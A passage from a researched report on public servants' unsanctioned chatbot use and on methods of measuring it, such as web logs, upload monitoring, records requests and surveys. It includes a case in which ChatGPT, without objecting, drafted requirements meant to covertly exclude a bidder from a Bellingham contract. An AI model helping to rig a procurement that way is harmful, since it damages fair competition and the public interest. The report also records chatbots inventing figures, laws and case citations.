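These replies can't be treated as a sample of what the 900 did. A senior manager had asked only for good examples, so someone who had summarised a child's file had nothing suitable to offer. The manager already knew that the recipients had visited the site, and reminded them in the same email of the department's policies and their own responsibilities, so anyone with something to hide had little reason to reply. Some of the visits were nine months old by then, and an employee who had opened ChatGPT once and forgotten about it would also have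 had little reason to reply.

The list of uses is also too vague to help estimate c, the share of tasks that are consequential, because "document writing" could mean a newsletter or a case plan. The email does provide evidence about disclosure, since the employer directly asked people it had already identified and received almost no information. OVIC concluded from the response that the department did not know the nature, extent or appropriateness of ChatGPT use among its staff.

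### What the employer could see

OVIC said the department had "almost no visibility" of how staff used generative AI. The department had no technical means of checking whether anyone had entered personal information. It could block websites, but OVIC found no evidence that it had blocked any chatbot. By the time of the report, it had started to monitor its logs continuously for particular AI tools and to send automatic reminders of the rules to staff who used them. This monitoring gives a more up-to-date count of visitors but does not show what work they used the tools for.

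Other Victorian departments were in a similar position. OVIC wrote to all of them and to Victoria Police in February 2024, and received a single reply on behalf of the whole government that April. OVIC's *Question on notice*, its written answers to a parliamentary committee in 2026, reports that, according to this reply, public bodies generally knew about AI projects they had set up but knew much less about the tools employees opened on their own.

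The same document gives results from questions OVIC asked Victorian public bodies in 2024. About 20 percent reported using generative AI, 26 percent were planning to, 48 percent were not using it and 5 percent were unsure. An organisation that cannot see what its employees do will answer mainly on the basis of its official projects. In late 2023 the child protection department could have answered "not using" in good faith while hundreds of its staff were visiting ChatGPT. OVIC planned to repeat the questions in 2026. It also told the committee that organisations had reported incidents of staff entering personal information into public AI tools, but it did not say how many.

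### The compliance notice and its unpublished results

OVIC found that the department had broken two of the state's privacy principles by failing to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and to protect it from unauthorised disclosure. At the time of the court report, the department relied on general policies and training, and on three sessions for managers in May 2023 that touched on the risks of generative AI. Rachel Dixon, the deputy commissioner for privacy, judged that guidance alone could not control the risks in child protection. She served a compliance notice on 3 September 2024, and failing to comply with it is a criminal offence.

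The notice applied to child protection staff, not to the rest of the department. It required the department to:

- tell these staff not to use web-based AI text tools in their official duties, by a deadline that OVIC later extended to 24 September 2024
- block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly, from 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026
- scan regularly for similar new tools so that it could block those too, over the same two years
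- prevent these staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot, over the same two years
- notify OVIC as it put each measure in place
- report on how well the measures were working, in March and September of 2025 and again in March and September of 2026

The list of blocked tools did not cover AI features built into ordinary search engines. The department could ask OVIC to lift any of the blocks early if it produced evidence that other controls would protect personal information just as well.

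Once a site is blocked, a web log can at most record failed attempts to reach it, and it misses employees who switch to a private phone. If the department's reports relied on logs, a fall in traffic would have shown that the block worked on office equipment, but not that staff had stopped using chatbots for casework. Repeating the file review, with older files mixed in as a check, would have provided better evidence.

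The contents of the four reports are not public. The first was due on 3 March 2025, within the period covered by OVIC's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), which describes the investigation and the notice but gives no results. The written answers of 2026 describe the case without mentioning the reports. The subject did not come up in February 2026, when the information commissioner, Sean Morrison, appeared at the *Performance of the Victorian Integrity Agencies 2023/24 and 2024/25* (2026) hearing of the state parliament's Integrity and Oversight Committee. None of these documents confirms that the department delivered its reports or suggests that it failed to.

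At that hearing, Morrison said that OVIC now uses preliminary inquiries more often, working with an agency to fix a problem without a full investigation. An investigation can take six months to a year, and OVIC is a small office. The change may well bring quicker improvements at more agencies. But the log count, the file review and the ten replies all became public through a full investigation, so outsiders may see fewer such figures if OVIC conducts fewer full investigations.

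The obligation to block chatbots ended on 5 November 2026. The notice sets no conditions after that date, although the privacy principles still apply. The department could therefore keep the blocks, remove them or give child protection staff an approved tool. By early December, neither the department nor OVIC appeared to have announced what the department would do.

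## Eindhoven: a month of uploads and other checks on staff traffic

The web logs in Victoria showed that employees had opened ChatGPT, but not what they had shared with it. In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch city of Eindhoven examined the files that its staff had uploaded to public AI websites. It counted 2,368 files, including youth care documents, uploaded between 23 September and 23 October.

### What the 2,368 files were

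The city reported a data breach to the Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, on 23 October. *Privacy and LLMs*, an article by Lintermans for a company that gives workshops on AI, summarises the city's announcement and a letter to its council. The letter mentioned Youth Act records, internal reports and CVs, mainly from social services. Dutch municipalities arrange youth care under the Youth Act, so these records may contain information the city uses to decide what help a child gets. It is less clear whether the CVs were uploaded for official work. A manager may have wanted to compare job applicants, or an employee may have wanted help with their own CV.

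Staff uploaded an average of about 103 files per working day over the 23 working days in the period. The number of people involved cannot be worked out from the total, because a hundred people uploading one file every working day would produce almost the same total as 1,184 people uploading two files each over the month. The number of tasks is also unclear, since an official may upload five documents to get one summary, or use one uploaded report for several letters.

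Lintermans reports that the city found "many files containing personal data of residents and employees" but gives no number for them. The 2,368 figure is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the files with personal data, not as a count of confidential documents.

Lintermans calls the thirty days a sample period and reports that the city could not determine how much staff had uploaded earlier. The period ends on the day of the breach report, which would fit a monitoring system that keeps about a month of detailed records. If so, nobody chose the month for being unusual, and it is a reasonable guide to the months just before it.

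The missing records also affected residents. Lintermans says the city could not inform the people affected personally because it did not know how much staff had uploaded earlier. This explains why it could not contact people whose files were uploaded before 23 September, but it is a weaker explanation for the people in the files from the month the city did examine. *AI in the Workplace*, a law firm's note from February (Westhoeve, 2026), still described the scope and impact as unclear, and blamed ignorance and convenience rather than malice.

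Eindhoven then blocked public AI sites such as ChatGPT, limited staff to Microsoft's Copilot inside the city's secured environment, and tightened its monitoring. It also asked OpenAI to delete the files. As with the Victorian block, a later fall in uploads from office computers would not show that staff had stopped giving files to public chatbots. The city acknowledged that AI had clear benefits and that employees had been using it to improve their work, so they probably still wanted to use it.

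Eindhoven also had more reason than most cities to check what its staff uploaded. The regulator had intensified its supervision of the city on 1 March 2023 and made data breaches one of its five indicators, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Reactie voortgangsrapportage geïntensiveerd toezicht* (2024), a letter to the city's executive. Whether or not that supervision led to the check, a city that expects questions from a regulator is more likely than others to find and report uploads. The figure is therefore no evidence that Eindhoven's staff were more careless than staff elsewhere.

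### How upload monitoring works

A browser encrypts its traffic with a chatbot's site. An ordinary web log therefore contains little more than the site's address, the time, the device and perhaps the amount of data. To count files, an institution has to decrypt the traffic or record the upload before the browser encrypts it. Lintermans does not describe Eindhoven's system, but a common arrangement works like this:

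1. The institution installs its own security certificate on office computers and routes their web traffic through a filtering server.
2. When an employee opens a chatbot, the server makes one encrypted connection to the browser and another to the chatbot's site. It can read whatever passes between the two.
3. The server compares the site's address with a list of known AI services.
4. When the employee attaches a document, the browser sends it in a different kind of request from an ordinary page visit. The server records the user, the time, the site, and the file's name, type and size.
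5. If the institution has switched on content inspection, software searches the document for personal data and then logs the upload, blocks it or alerts someone.

File names alone may be enough to recognise a youth care record. Searching the contents is more thorough, but it misses some sensitive files and wrongly flags others. In Dutch documents, an obvious search target is the citizen service number, a nine-digit identifier with a built-in check. The software multiplies the first eight digits by 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 respectively, adds the results and subtracts the ninth digit. The number is valid only if the answer is divisible by 11.

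About one in eleven random nine-digit numbers also passes. A spreadsheet with thirty nine-digit invoice numbers and no personal data has roughly a 94 percent chance of containing at least one apparent citizen service number (1 − (10/11)³⁰). A four-page account of a family's troubles may contain no such number and go unnoticed. To count files with personal data reliably, people need to open at least a sample of them.

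### What a count of files leaves out

The caseworker in the opening example pasted forty pages from a case file into ChatGPT. A count of uploaded files would not include them. The filtering server could in principle read pasted text too, but pasted documents are harder to count because they have to be distinguished from ordinary prompts. The institution would have to set a rule, for example that anything over a thousand words counts as a document. It would also have to decide whether to store what its employees type.

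Like a web log, the method misses private phones, which neither carry the institution's certificate nor send their traffic through its server. It also misses new chatbots that are not on the list of AI services, because they look like any other website. Eindhoven's staff therefore probably gave chatbots more material that month than the 2,368 files, though nobody can say how much more.

An auditor also can't always identify unsanctioned use by comparing traffic with a list of approved tools. A free ChatGPT account and an account under an employer's contract can use the same web address, and a list of visited sites does not show which account the employee logged into.

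Even a complete record of uploads would not show their purpose. An official might upload a Youth Act record to summarize it before deciding on a family's request, to translate it for a parent, or to remove the names before a training session. Only the first use clearly feeds into a decision. Telling these uses apart requires the prompt, so the Eindhoven count shows that sensitive files reached the chatbots but cannot be used to calculate c, the consequential share of tasks.

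### Why breach reports do not count chatbot use

A national regulator could count such uploads if every institution reported them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Datalekkenrapportage 2025* (2026) records 39,407 data breaches reported in 2025, 8,242 of them from public administration, but has no separate category for chatbots. Its chapter on AI covers criminals' use of the technology for phishing, not employees pasting files into it.

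The categories do allow a very loose upper limit on reported chatbot breaches. Letters account for 25,189 of the reports and emails for 4,245. Most of the rest are cyberattacks, mix-ups between customers' files, accidental publication, lost devices or papers, and wrong access settings. Another 4,074 are listed under "other". If the regulator put all chatbot breaches there, organisations of all kinds reported at most 4,074 of them. The real number is presumably much lower, since "other" also includes every other kind of breach that doesn't fit a named category.

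Changes in the total are not a reliable measure of chatbot use either. Reports rose from 25,694 in 2023 to 37,839 in 2024, but in 2024 the regulator let more organisations report several breaches at once, and a cyberattack on one company produced 5,407 reports. The regulator's annual report gave the 2025 total as 44,374, but a correction later removed almost 5,000 reports, more than the whole "other" category.

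A breach report is also the wrong unit for measuring use. Eindhoven reported its month of uploads as a data breach, and if it filed a single report, those 2,368 files count the same in the national total as one letter sent to the wrong address.

The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, said in *Caution*, a press release from August 2024, that it had recently received "several" reports of employees sharing personal data with chatbots. The trade publication Computable describes two of them. An employee of a GP practice had entered patients' medical data, against the practice's rules, and an employee of a telecom company had entered a file that included customers' addresses. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches*, apparently about the same warning, says reports have increased but gives no figures, so it adds little.

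What counts as a breach depends partly on the employer's rules. According to Computable, the regulator considers it a breach when employees enter personal data into a chatbot on their own initiative and against agreements with their employer. If the use is part of the organisation's policy, it is not a breach, though it is often unlawful. Two officials could therefore upload identical files to the same chatbot and only one upload would belong in the breach statistics, which in principle suits a count of unsanctioned use. Eindhoven reported its employees' uploads, which suggests that it regarded them as outside its policy. Tolerated use fits neither description well, because the manager has neither forbidden it nor adopted it as policy.

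The larger problem is that somebody has to notice a breach before it can be reported. A person who receives a stranger's letter can return it or complain, which may help explain why letters dominate the figures. When an official uploads a youth care record to ChatGPT, there is no recipient who would alert the council. The regulator also received 1,376 tips about breaches in 2025, which it uses to check whether organisations have reported them, but a family that does not know about the upload cannot send a tip.

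The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Misbruik van persoonsgegevens door gemeenteambtenaren* (2026) found that councils struggle to detect even deliberate misuse of personal data by their employees, and do not always treat it as a breach. The regulator urged councils to share their experiences even where this might damage their reputation. Using a chatbot to save time on a summary is different from deliberate misuse, but councils face the same two problems with chatbot uploads, and an employee who sees nothing wrong with an upload has no reason to mention it.

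### Users, minutes and people

An official at an English council has described more than a thousand users a month in the council's traffic to ChatGPT. This is the same kind of evidence as the Victorian log count, and it also doesn't show what people typed. Calculating a rate would require the size of the workforce. A thousand users would be 20 percent of staff if 5,000 had network accounts, but 5 percent if 20,000 did.

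The Victorian count of nearly 900 also covered a longer period, six months rather than one. A monthly count leaves out anyone who didn't visit that month, so the English council's six-month total would be at least as high as its highest monthly count, and probably higher. The English figure suggests heavier use in absolute terms, though not necessarily by a larger share of staff.

Companies that sell monitoring software have records from many employers. Harmonic Security's 2026 study covers 1.9 million session minutes, and press accounts quote a figure of 64.5 percent from it without making clear what that is a percentage of. Shares of minutes, sessions and people can differ greatly. Suppose one employee spends 600 minutes a month on a personal chatbot account and nine colleagues each spend 30 minutes on an approved one. Personal use then makes up 69 percent of the minutes but 10 percent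 of the users. If that employee leaves the chatbot open in a browser tab during lunch, the personal share of minutes may rise further even though no extra work passes through the chatbot.

None of those percentages would give p, the share of all staff who use unsanctioned accounts, because people who use no AI do not appear in a total of AI minutes. Organisations that buy such software are not a random sample of employers. They may have bought it because they already suspected a problem, or because they are stricter than most and so have less unsanctioned use. Harmonic Security, like several of the survey sponsors, benefits if the problem looks large. The 64.5 percent figure should not be applied to public servants.

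### Monitoring on the device

Endpoint monitoring software, which is installed on the employee's computer, can fill some of the gaps in network records. It can record that an employee copied text from a case management system and pasted it into a browser, even if no file was involved. It can also list the programs that run on the machine, which is useful for detecting AI agents. An agent may read a whole folder of documents without the user uploading anything, and may contact a provider at a different address from its public chatbot. The list is also useful for detecting models that run entirely on the computer, because they produce no chatbot traffic.

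However, a detector can separate unsanctioned AI programs from approved ones only if it has an up-to-date list of what the institution has approved. It may also confuse an AI agent with ordinary software that opens many files and contacts outside servers. A fair test would run it on computers whose programs the testers already know, including harmless ones that behave like agents. As in the Victorian file review, false alarms could outnumber real cases. If 2 percent of 10,000 computers run an unapproved agent, a detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others will produce 180 correct alerts and 490 false ones.

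Endpoint monitoring still does not cover private phones. On office computers, it could record enough text to show what an official was asking a chatbot for. But an institution that keeps this text creates another copy of the case files it is trying to protect, and may have to disclose that copy in response to a records request.

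## Washington State: chat histories released under public records law

Cascade PBS and KNKX, two public broadcasters, asked nearly a dozen cities in Washington State for two years of ChatGPT histories and received thousands of pages, mainly from Everett and Bellingham. The pages included the prompts staff had written, which were missing from the published figures on file uploads in Eindhoven. Sanford (2025) described the histories in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*.

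The requests relied on public records law, which lets anyone ask to see documents that officials produce while doing public business. Such a request can obtain text that the employer has never seen and that is stored on a provider's servers, but it depends on the employees' cooperation. The city has to find out who has a ChatGPT history, the users have to export it, and a records officer then blacks out whatever the law protects. Some of the released histories end with the user asking ChatGPT how to export them, probably because the city had just told staff about the request.

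### What the staff asked for

Most of the conversations were mundane. Staff debugged code, formatted spreadsheets, summarised meeting notes and softened the tone of emails. A firefighter asked for fictional medical emergencies to train recruits. Some staff also used chatbots for personal tasks, including essays for a college course and cover letters for jobs elsewhere.

Other conversations were about clearly consequential work. Planners in both cities used ChatGPT to update parts of their comprehensive plans, the documents that set out a city's future development. In Everett, a staffer asked it what percentage of each racial group had burdensome housing costs, and complained when it repeatedly got the figures wrong. The city council later approved updates that included large paragraphs of ChatGPT's text, and Sanford found no apparent factual errors in the published version.

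ChatGPT also summarised 29 public comments on Everett's draft plan as showing "significant concerns" about rapid development. A staffer who had read the comments objected that they were supportive of more housing overall. If the staffer had relied on the summary, the people revising the plan might have heard nearly the opposite of what residents wrote.

Another Everett staffer uploaded a draft tenant protection ordinance and asked which policy questions the city should consider. The task counts as consequential because it was part of the work on a law, but Sanford does not report that any of the answer ended up in the ordinance.

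Replies to residents are harder to classify. *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* (2025), the second part of Sanford's series, describes a Bellingham resident who complained about an unploughed street and received an answer written almost entirely by ChatGPT. She felt that nobody had read her email, but the reply decided nothing about her rights or money. Another official asked a chatbot for "a sympathetic response" to an older resident who could not afford the utility bills. That reply would be consequential if it decided whether the resident got help, but the prompt alone doesn't show whether it did.

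For several documents, Sanford could compare the chat with the final text:

| Document | How much of it came from ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Everett mayor's letter urging a member of Congress to co-sponsor a drone bill | all of it, from a three-sentence prompt |
| Bellingham's reply about snow ploughing | all but four words |
| 23 letters of support for Everett's application for $7 million in federal housing money | almost all the letters were identical to ChatGPT's versions |
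| Bellingham's draft policy on AI | parts of 7 of the 10 guiding principles |
| Bellingham mayor's letter supporting a grant for the Lummi Nation | about half the sentences, in full or in part |
| Everett mayor's speech at a transit meeting | only a vague resemblance |

The released records let readers compare the chats with the final texts, which web logs and surveys do not. A reader who had only the finished speech and drone letter might well guess wrongly about ChatGPT's part in both. Even with the chats, nobody can say how using ChatGPT affected the decisions. The congressman had not sponsored the drone bill by the time of the story, and the Lummi Nation did not get its grant, but letters written without ChatGPT might have done no better.

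Sanford found many ChatGPT errors in drafts, including invented passenger numbers for Bellingham's airport and a nonexistent state law, and reports that staff corrected most of them. Chat histories reveal caught errors better than missed ones, because users who spot a false figure often complain to the chatbot. Those who miss it just copy the text, so finding missed errors requires checking the final documents.

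No one has published a count of the conversations by type of task, so the share that is consequential is still unknown. The number of pages is no substitute, because one pasted report can fill more pages than fifty short requests. Two people could produce a count by each classifying a random sample of 400 conversations and comparing their results. If a tenth of the sample were consequential, the sampling error would be about three percentage points either way. Disagreements over cases like the utility bill might add more uncertainty than that.

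Until someone does this, the examples above show the range of uses but not how common each one was. Reporters choose striking cases, so they are more likely to cover a mayor's letter to Congress than a reformatted spreadsheet.

### The Bellingham billing contract

The most serious case came out in a later story, KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to 'exclude' vendor from city contract*. In January 2025, Bellingham put an employee in charge of replacing its utility billing software, which handles more than 400,000 payments a year. Five vendors demonstrated their software to finance, IT and public works staff, who narrowed the choice to Origin SmartCity and VertexOne, a Houston company. After further demonstrations in late February, the employee told a colleague that VertexOne was "by far everyone's strong preference" on technology.

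State law generally requires a city to invite competing bids before it awards such a contract. The employee asked the purchasing manager whether Bellingham could skip this step by joining another city's contract with VertexOne. The manager said no, and in March the employee began writing the invitation with ChatGPT's help.

It included a list of 350 requirements that bidders had to address. The employee asked ChatGPT for requirements that would "favor VertexOne over Origin Smart City". Two of the five it suggested appear word for word in the final list. For one of these, bidders must have at least ten years of "financial viability" and a plan for long-term support. ChatGPT explained that this would suit VertexOne because it was the more established supplier.

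ChatGPT had also mentioned that Origin used another company's software for part of its platform. The employee asked for a requirement that ruled out products built on someone else's platform, then told ChatGPT to make it exclude Origin "without explicitly saying so". ChatGPT did this without objecting, and the final list included the result verbatim. In all, at least 16 of the 350 requirements (under 5 percent) match text in the chats, but KNKX could not tell whether ChatGPT had influenced others.

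Thirteen companies applied. The employee sat on the selection committee, whose members all gave VertexOne full marks in every category except cost. VertexOne scored 275 points and Origin came second with 190. VertexOne bid $2.5 million over five years, and Origin bid $1.45 million over the same period. Mayor Kim Lund approved a $2.7 million contract with VertexOne on 17 June 2025.

The chats and the matching requirements are documented, but the claim that the employee rigged the bid is still an allegation. A procurement lawyer told KNKX that the exchanges sounded like a "major red flag" but declined to draw a legal conclusion without the full facts. Nothing in the records indicated that the employee had a financial interest in VertexOne.

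The city brought in an independent investigator after the reporters contacted it in December 2025. Lund called the allegations very serious, but said a first assessment indicated "more context than what's available at face value". The city expected the investigation to finish in early 2026. By early December 2026 it did not appear to have published the result, so there is no known official finding that faults or clears the employee.

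It is also unclear whether the requirements changed the outcome. The staff involved already preferred VertexOne weeks before the first of these prompts, so VertexOne might have won anyway. The committee still scored Origin's bid and ranked it second despite the requirement aimed at Origin. That requirement may have lowered Origin's score, or hurt some of the other bidders, several of whom offered to do the work for under $1 million. Comparing scores with and without the 16 requirements from ChatGPT would help answer this, but KNKX reported only the totals.

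According to the same lawyer, cases like this usually come to light through a whistleblower, because wording that favours one bidder tends to look like ordinary technical detail. Neither of the methods used in Victoria would have found this case, because the employee's purpose appears only in the prompts. A web log would have recorded an employee visiting ChatGPT, and an expert reading the requirements would have seen nothing strange about a city wanting a financially stable supplier.

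### A city manager's 1,974 sessions

*Rewrite this as a new ordinance*, published in November 2026 by Transformer, an online publication about AI, gives a fuller record of one official's use. It draws on the ChatGPT history of Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people. Spell gave the reporter an export of the account's full history, which covered nearly three years. Few officials would do this, so Kingsland is a poor guide to other cities.

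Spell's chat history contains 1,974 sessions on a free account between November 2023 and September 2026, or about 56 a month. The survey of Canadian public servants discussed earlier suggested that the average user used AI on eight or nine occasions a month. Sessions and occasions are not directly comparable, because Spell may have used several sessions for one ordinance or some for private matters. Even so, the count shows how far one official's use can be from the average, and it comes from a record rather than from memory.

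Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026), published on 1 December, summarises how Kingsland, Georgia, came to adopt its data centre ordinance. In December 2025, Spell pasted rules proposed in DeKalb County into ChatGPT and asked it to rewrite them for Kingsland. The council adopted the result in March by three votes to none. Before the vote, one member praised the work but admitted not knowing who had written it. The ordinance allowed large data centres in "heavy industrial" zones, which Kingsland's code does not have, and let the city manager waive a rule on cooling systems.

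The city had held no public hearing, although Georgia law requires one before zoning decisions. Spell learned of the omission in April, at a meeting with Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper. Later that day, while working on a follow-up email to her, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound[ing] like we broke the law". Spell maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary.

The prompt is damaging, but Spell may have wanted either to hide a breach he recognised or to avoid conceding one he disputed. The prompt is also separate from the question of who wrote the ordinance, because a council can hold or skip a hearing whether its own lawyer or ChatGPT wrote the text.

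In early May the city published a notice about the ordinance. *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (News4JAX, 2026) reported that the city manager apologised in the notice for an "unintentional procedural oversight" and that the city proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days. *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reported that the council later rescinded the ordinance. The notice came more than six months before the chat history became public, so it contains no answer to the questions about ChatGPT.

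The closest thing to a reply from the city is what Spell, who handles much of Kingsland's communications himself, told the reporter, Steven Hsieh. According to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), a summary of Hsieh's report, Spell's position is that a person reviews every ordinance, and the city uses ChatGPT's text as written if it meets the city's needs without editing.

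The chat history offers a partial check on that claim. One prompt produced an anti-discrimination policy that passed four days later with only the contact details changed. An ordinance on water backflow passed almost unchanged within two weeks, after Spell had answered "yes" to each of ChatGPT's offers to write more of it. The water superintendent told Hsieh that a $25 annual fee in the package should have been a one-time charge. The wrong fee is better evidence that the review missed something than the unchanged text is, because a careful reviewer may leave a good draft alone.

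### Chats that never reached the reporters

The Washington requests produced histories from nearly every department in Everett and Bellingham but none from an elected official. Lund said she had used both ChatGPT and Claude as mayor. ChatGPT had not saved her chats because she was not logged in. Washington law requires officials to keep most types of records, but Lund described this work as "transitory" and said she now makes sure to log in. The request did not cover her Claude chats because the reporters had asked for ChatGPT histories.

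Employees could also withhold material by not disclosing a secret account, much as they could in a survey, or by deleting conversations before exporting the rest. The released files suggest that many people did not filter theirs thoroughly. They include a request for arguments against a boss's political opponent and the prompts about excluding Origin, which their author had good reason to hide. But the released chats don't show how many others employees withheld.

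A city could roughly estimate what share of its ChatGPT users the histories cover by comparing them with its own web logs. If 300 employees had visited ChatGPT on office computers and 60 had handed over a history, the reporters would have material from at most a fifth of the visitors. Neither part of the series gives such a comparison, or even the number of employees who supplied a history. Sanford's conclusion that use is widespread therefore rests on the volume of text and the range of departments.

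Records officers redacted some of the most sensitive content, including computer code that Bellingham used to track homeless encampments, details of an open police case and information from performance reviews. A person classifying the released text would therefore see a less sensitive mix of tasks than staff brought to ChatGPT, though a heavily redacted page is a sign that someone pasted in something confidential. Many other pages contained sensitive personal information that did not meet the legal threshold for redaction, so residents' details may have been exposed to OpenAI and then to the reporters.

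Sanford concentrated on Everett and Bellingham because they answered fastest and most fully, and says they are not outliers. Seattle was still releasing its records in instalments. How quickly a city responds may be related to how it treats chatbots. A city that encourages their use has less reason to worry about releasing the chats. Discouraging them may speed up a response by leaving fewer chats to release, or slow it down by giving the city more reason to check each page. Everett and Bellingham could therefore have more or less chatbot use than the other cities.

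### When the mayor approves

Both mayors said they encouraged staff to use AI. Everett had paid for standard ChatGPT subscriptions for four employees who asked for them, and the rest used free accounts. Everett's mayor, Cassie Franklin, called the first users "early adopters" who had begun experimenting on their own. Bellingham's IT director, Don Burdick, described a "permissive approach" that gave staff broad flexibility over which tools they used. Neither city had completed a full AI policy when the stories appeared.

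Most of this use was tolerated, which counts as unsanctioned because encouraging staff to use AI does not mean approving a particular free account or checking what goes into it. Calling it "shadow AI" would be misleading if the term implies that staff were hiding something from their employer. The four paid subscriptions come closer to being sanctioned, and Burdick's general permission could be read as informal approval of all the use.

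This limits what can be inferred from the histories about concealed use elsewhere. Staff whom the mayor encourages to use ChatGPT may ask it about anything, including many trivial things, whereas staff who have to hide their use may save it for tasks where it helps most. They may also avoid using it for their most sensitive work for fear of discovery. The mix of tasks in Everett could therefore differ from that in a department that bans chatbots, but the Washington records are not enough to determine how.

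Permission to use a tool did not cover everything employees did with it. In mid-2024, Everett's IT department issued guidance telling staff to label AI-generated material released to the public for policy decisions. None of the records Sanford reviewed carried a label, and some of Everett's unlabelled text dates from after the guidance. In Bellingham, Lund said that using AI to get around the purchasing rules was unacceptable whatever the investigation concluded.

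Kingsland fits the categories less well. The city has no documented AI policy, and nobody told the council before its votes that ChatGPT had written the texts. But Spell, who used ChatGPT, also runs the city's administration and is therefore the manager who might have tolerated its use. Under this report's definition, the use is still unsanctioned because the city never approved the account.

In the summer of 2025, Everett began telling staff to use only the government version of Microsoft's Copilot and to apply for an exemption to use ChatGPT or another chatbot. The city's IT director, Chris Fadden, cited Copilot's security, its servers in the United States and its fit with the city's existing data and software. Bellingham also encouraged staff to use Copilot but let them keep using other tools.

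The rule prohibited using free ChatGPT without an exemption, which the city had previously tolerated, so a later count would measure something different. Unsanctioned use in Everett could fall because employees moved to Copilot, or appear to fall because those who stayed with ChatGPT stopped mentioning it. It would be hard to tell which had happened from a second records request, because employees would have more reason to withhold a ChatGPT history than they did when the mayor was encouraging them.

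### Whether a chat is a public record

How well the method works in other states depends on how each one treats chats. UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* applies North Carolina's definition of a public record, which covers documentary material "regardless of physical form or characteristics", to the prompts that officials write as part of their duties. On that reading, the definition covers those prompts even when they are in a free account.

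The law is less settled in other states. Choi (2026), in *Public Records Act Meets AI*, describes a request to a Californian city for its "generative AI records" and expects that the state's law on prompts may soon be tested. In *25-ORD-365* (2025), a decision about a request for someone's ChatGPT history, the Kentucky Attorney General quotes an older passage on officials' notes and preliminary drafts, which Kentucky's law exempts from disclosure. Much of what people type into a chatbot could be described as a preliminary draft. If a state treated all prompts that way, most of what Sanford found would be exempt, including the instructions behind the Bellingham requirements, but the finished documents would remain public.

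Rules on how long to keep chats matter as much as rules on disclosure. Slides from a January meeting of the Georgia AI Advisory Council (2026) list "transitory by default" among the trends in how governments retain chatbot logs. An office may discard transitory records once they have served their purpose, and Lund described her unsaved chats in the same way. If employees can delete most chats within weeks, a request for two years of history will return very little, even if they use chatbots heavily.

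The Florida League of Cities' *Legal 101 What to Know About AI and Florida Law* (2025) advises cities to keep logs that support a decision for as long as the related case, and to put the city clerk in charge of where chats are stored and how staff export them. This would preserve the most important conversations but distort a count of chats, because routine ones would disappear first and consequential ones would make up a growing share of the rest. If an employee used a personal account, the clerk would still depend on that employee to say which chats had supported a decision.

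## Judges and their staff

The federal Freedom of Information Act does not cover the courts, so reporters could not obtain a US federal judge's chats through a request like the ones in Washington State. The most detailed accounts of chatbot use in federal judges' offices come from two judges who withdrew faulty orders in the summer of 2025, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi. That October, Senate Judiciary Committee chair Charles Grassley asked both whether AI had played a part, and each replied that a staff member had used a chatbot.

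### Two orders that skipped review

On 30 June 2025, Neals refused to dismiss an investors' class action against the drug company CorMedix. About three weeks later, a lawyer for the defendants wrote to the court about errors in the opinion. The errors listed in a letter from Grassley (2025) include statements that the defendants denied making, quotations that do not appear in the cited decisions, and wrong outcomes for cited cases.

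Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on the opinion without permission and without telling anyone. Neals did not allow generative AI for legal research or drafting, but had told staff this only orally. The intern's law school also prohibited it. Neals has since put the rule in writing.

On 20 July, Wingate issued a temporary restraining order in a suit that a teachers' union and others had brought against Mississippi officials. The order misquoted state law and referred to people who were not part of the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. A law clerk had used Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the case, Wingate (2025) wrote. A second clerk now reviews every draft, and staff attach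 a printout of every cited case. Wingate described no rule on staff use of AI, either before or after the mistake.

The intern's use of ChatGPT was unsanctioned. The clerk's use of Perplexity is harder to classify, because Wingate did not say whether the clerk had permission. Neither judge said whether the account was free, paid for by the user or provided by the court.

Each judge described several levels of review and wrote that an early draft had reached the public docket by mistake before any of them took place. Neither explained how that happened. Their letters, dated a day apart and addressed to the same official, use almost the same sentences on this point, so they are not two independent accounts.

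If the judges' explanation is correct, outsiders learned about the chatbots only because each draft contained false material and someone posted it unchecked. If a reviewer had caught the errors, there would have been no public trace of them. Even after the withdrawals, the court records did not reveal the cause. Neals's final opinion mentions a "preliminary draft opinion" issued inadvertently, and Wingate called the mistakes "clerical" in an order of 1 August. The two cases are therefore a minimum, perhaps a very low one. The law professor Christina Frohock pointed out in Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use* that no one can compel judges to explain such errors.

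### A random sample of federal judges

A survey is a better way to find out how common such use is. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues drew a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 serving bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. They emailed the sampled judges a questionnaire in December 2025, and 112 (22 percent) responded. Random sampling is an advantage over most surveys of public servants, but the judges could still choose whether to reply.

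Jaitley and colleagues asked judges how often they used twelve named tools "in your work as a judge". About 62 percent had used at least one, and 22 percent used one weekly or daily. Giesecke's 2024 figure for judges and judicial staff in state and local government was 13 percent.

The survey reported use of each tool by name, so chatbots can be counted separately from legal research products. The most widely used tools were the AI features of Westlaw, a legal database, at 38 percent (43 judges). ChatGPT came next at 29 percent (32 judges), followed by CoCounsel, an AI assistant for legal work, at 21 percent, and Copilot and Gemini at 15 percent each. The survey did not cover account types, so the judges who used ChatGPT may have had free accounts or licences from their courts.

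Of the 32 judges who used ChatGPT, none used it daily, 5 used it weekly, 8 monthly and 19 rarely. If "rarely" means once every four months, they used it about 34 times a month in total, or roughly once each. Canadian public servants who used AI did so eight or nine times a month each, but that figure covers AI of all kinds.

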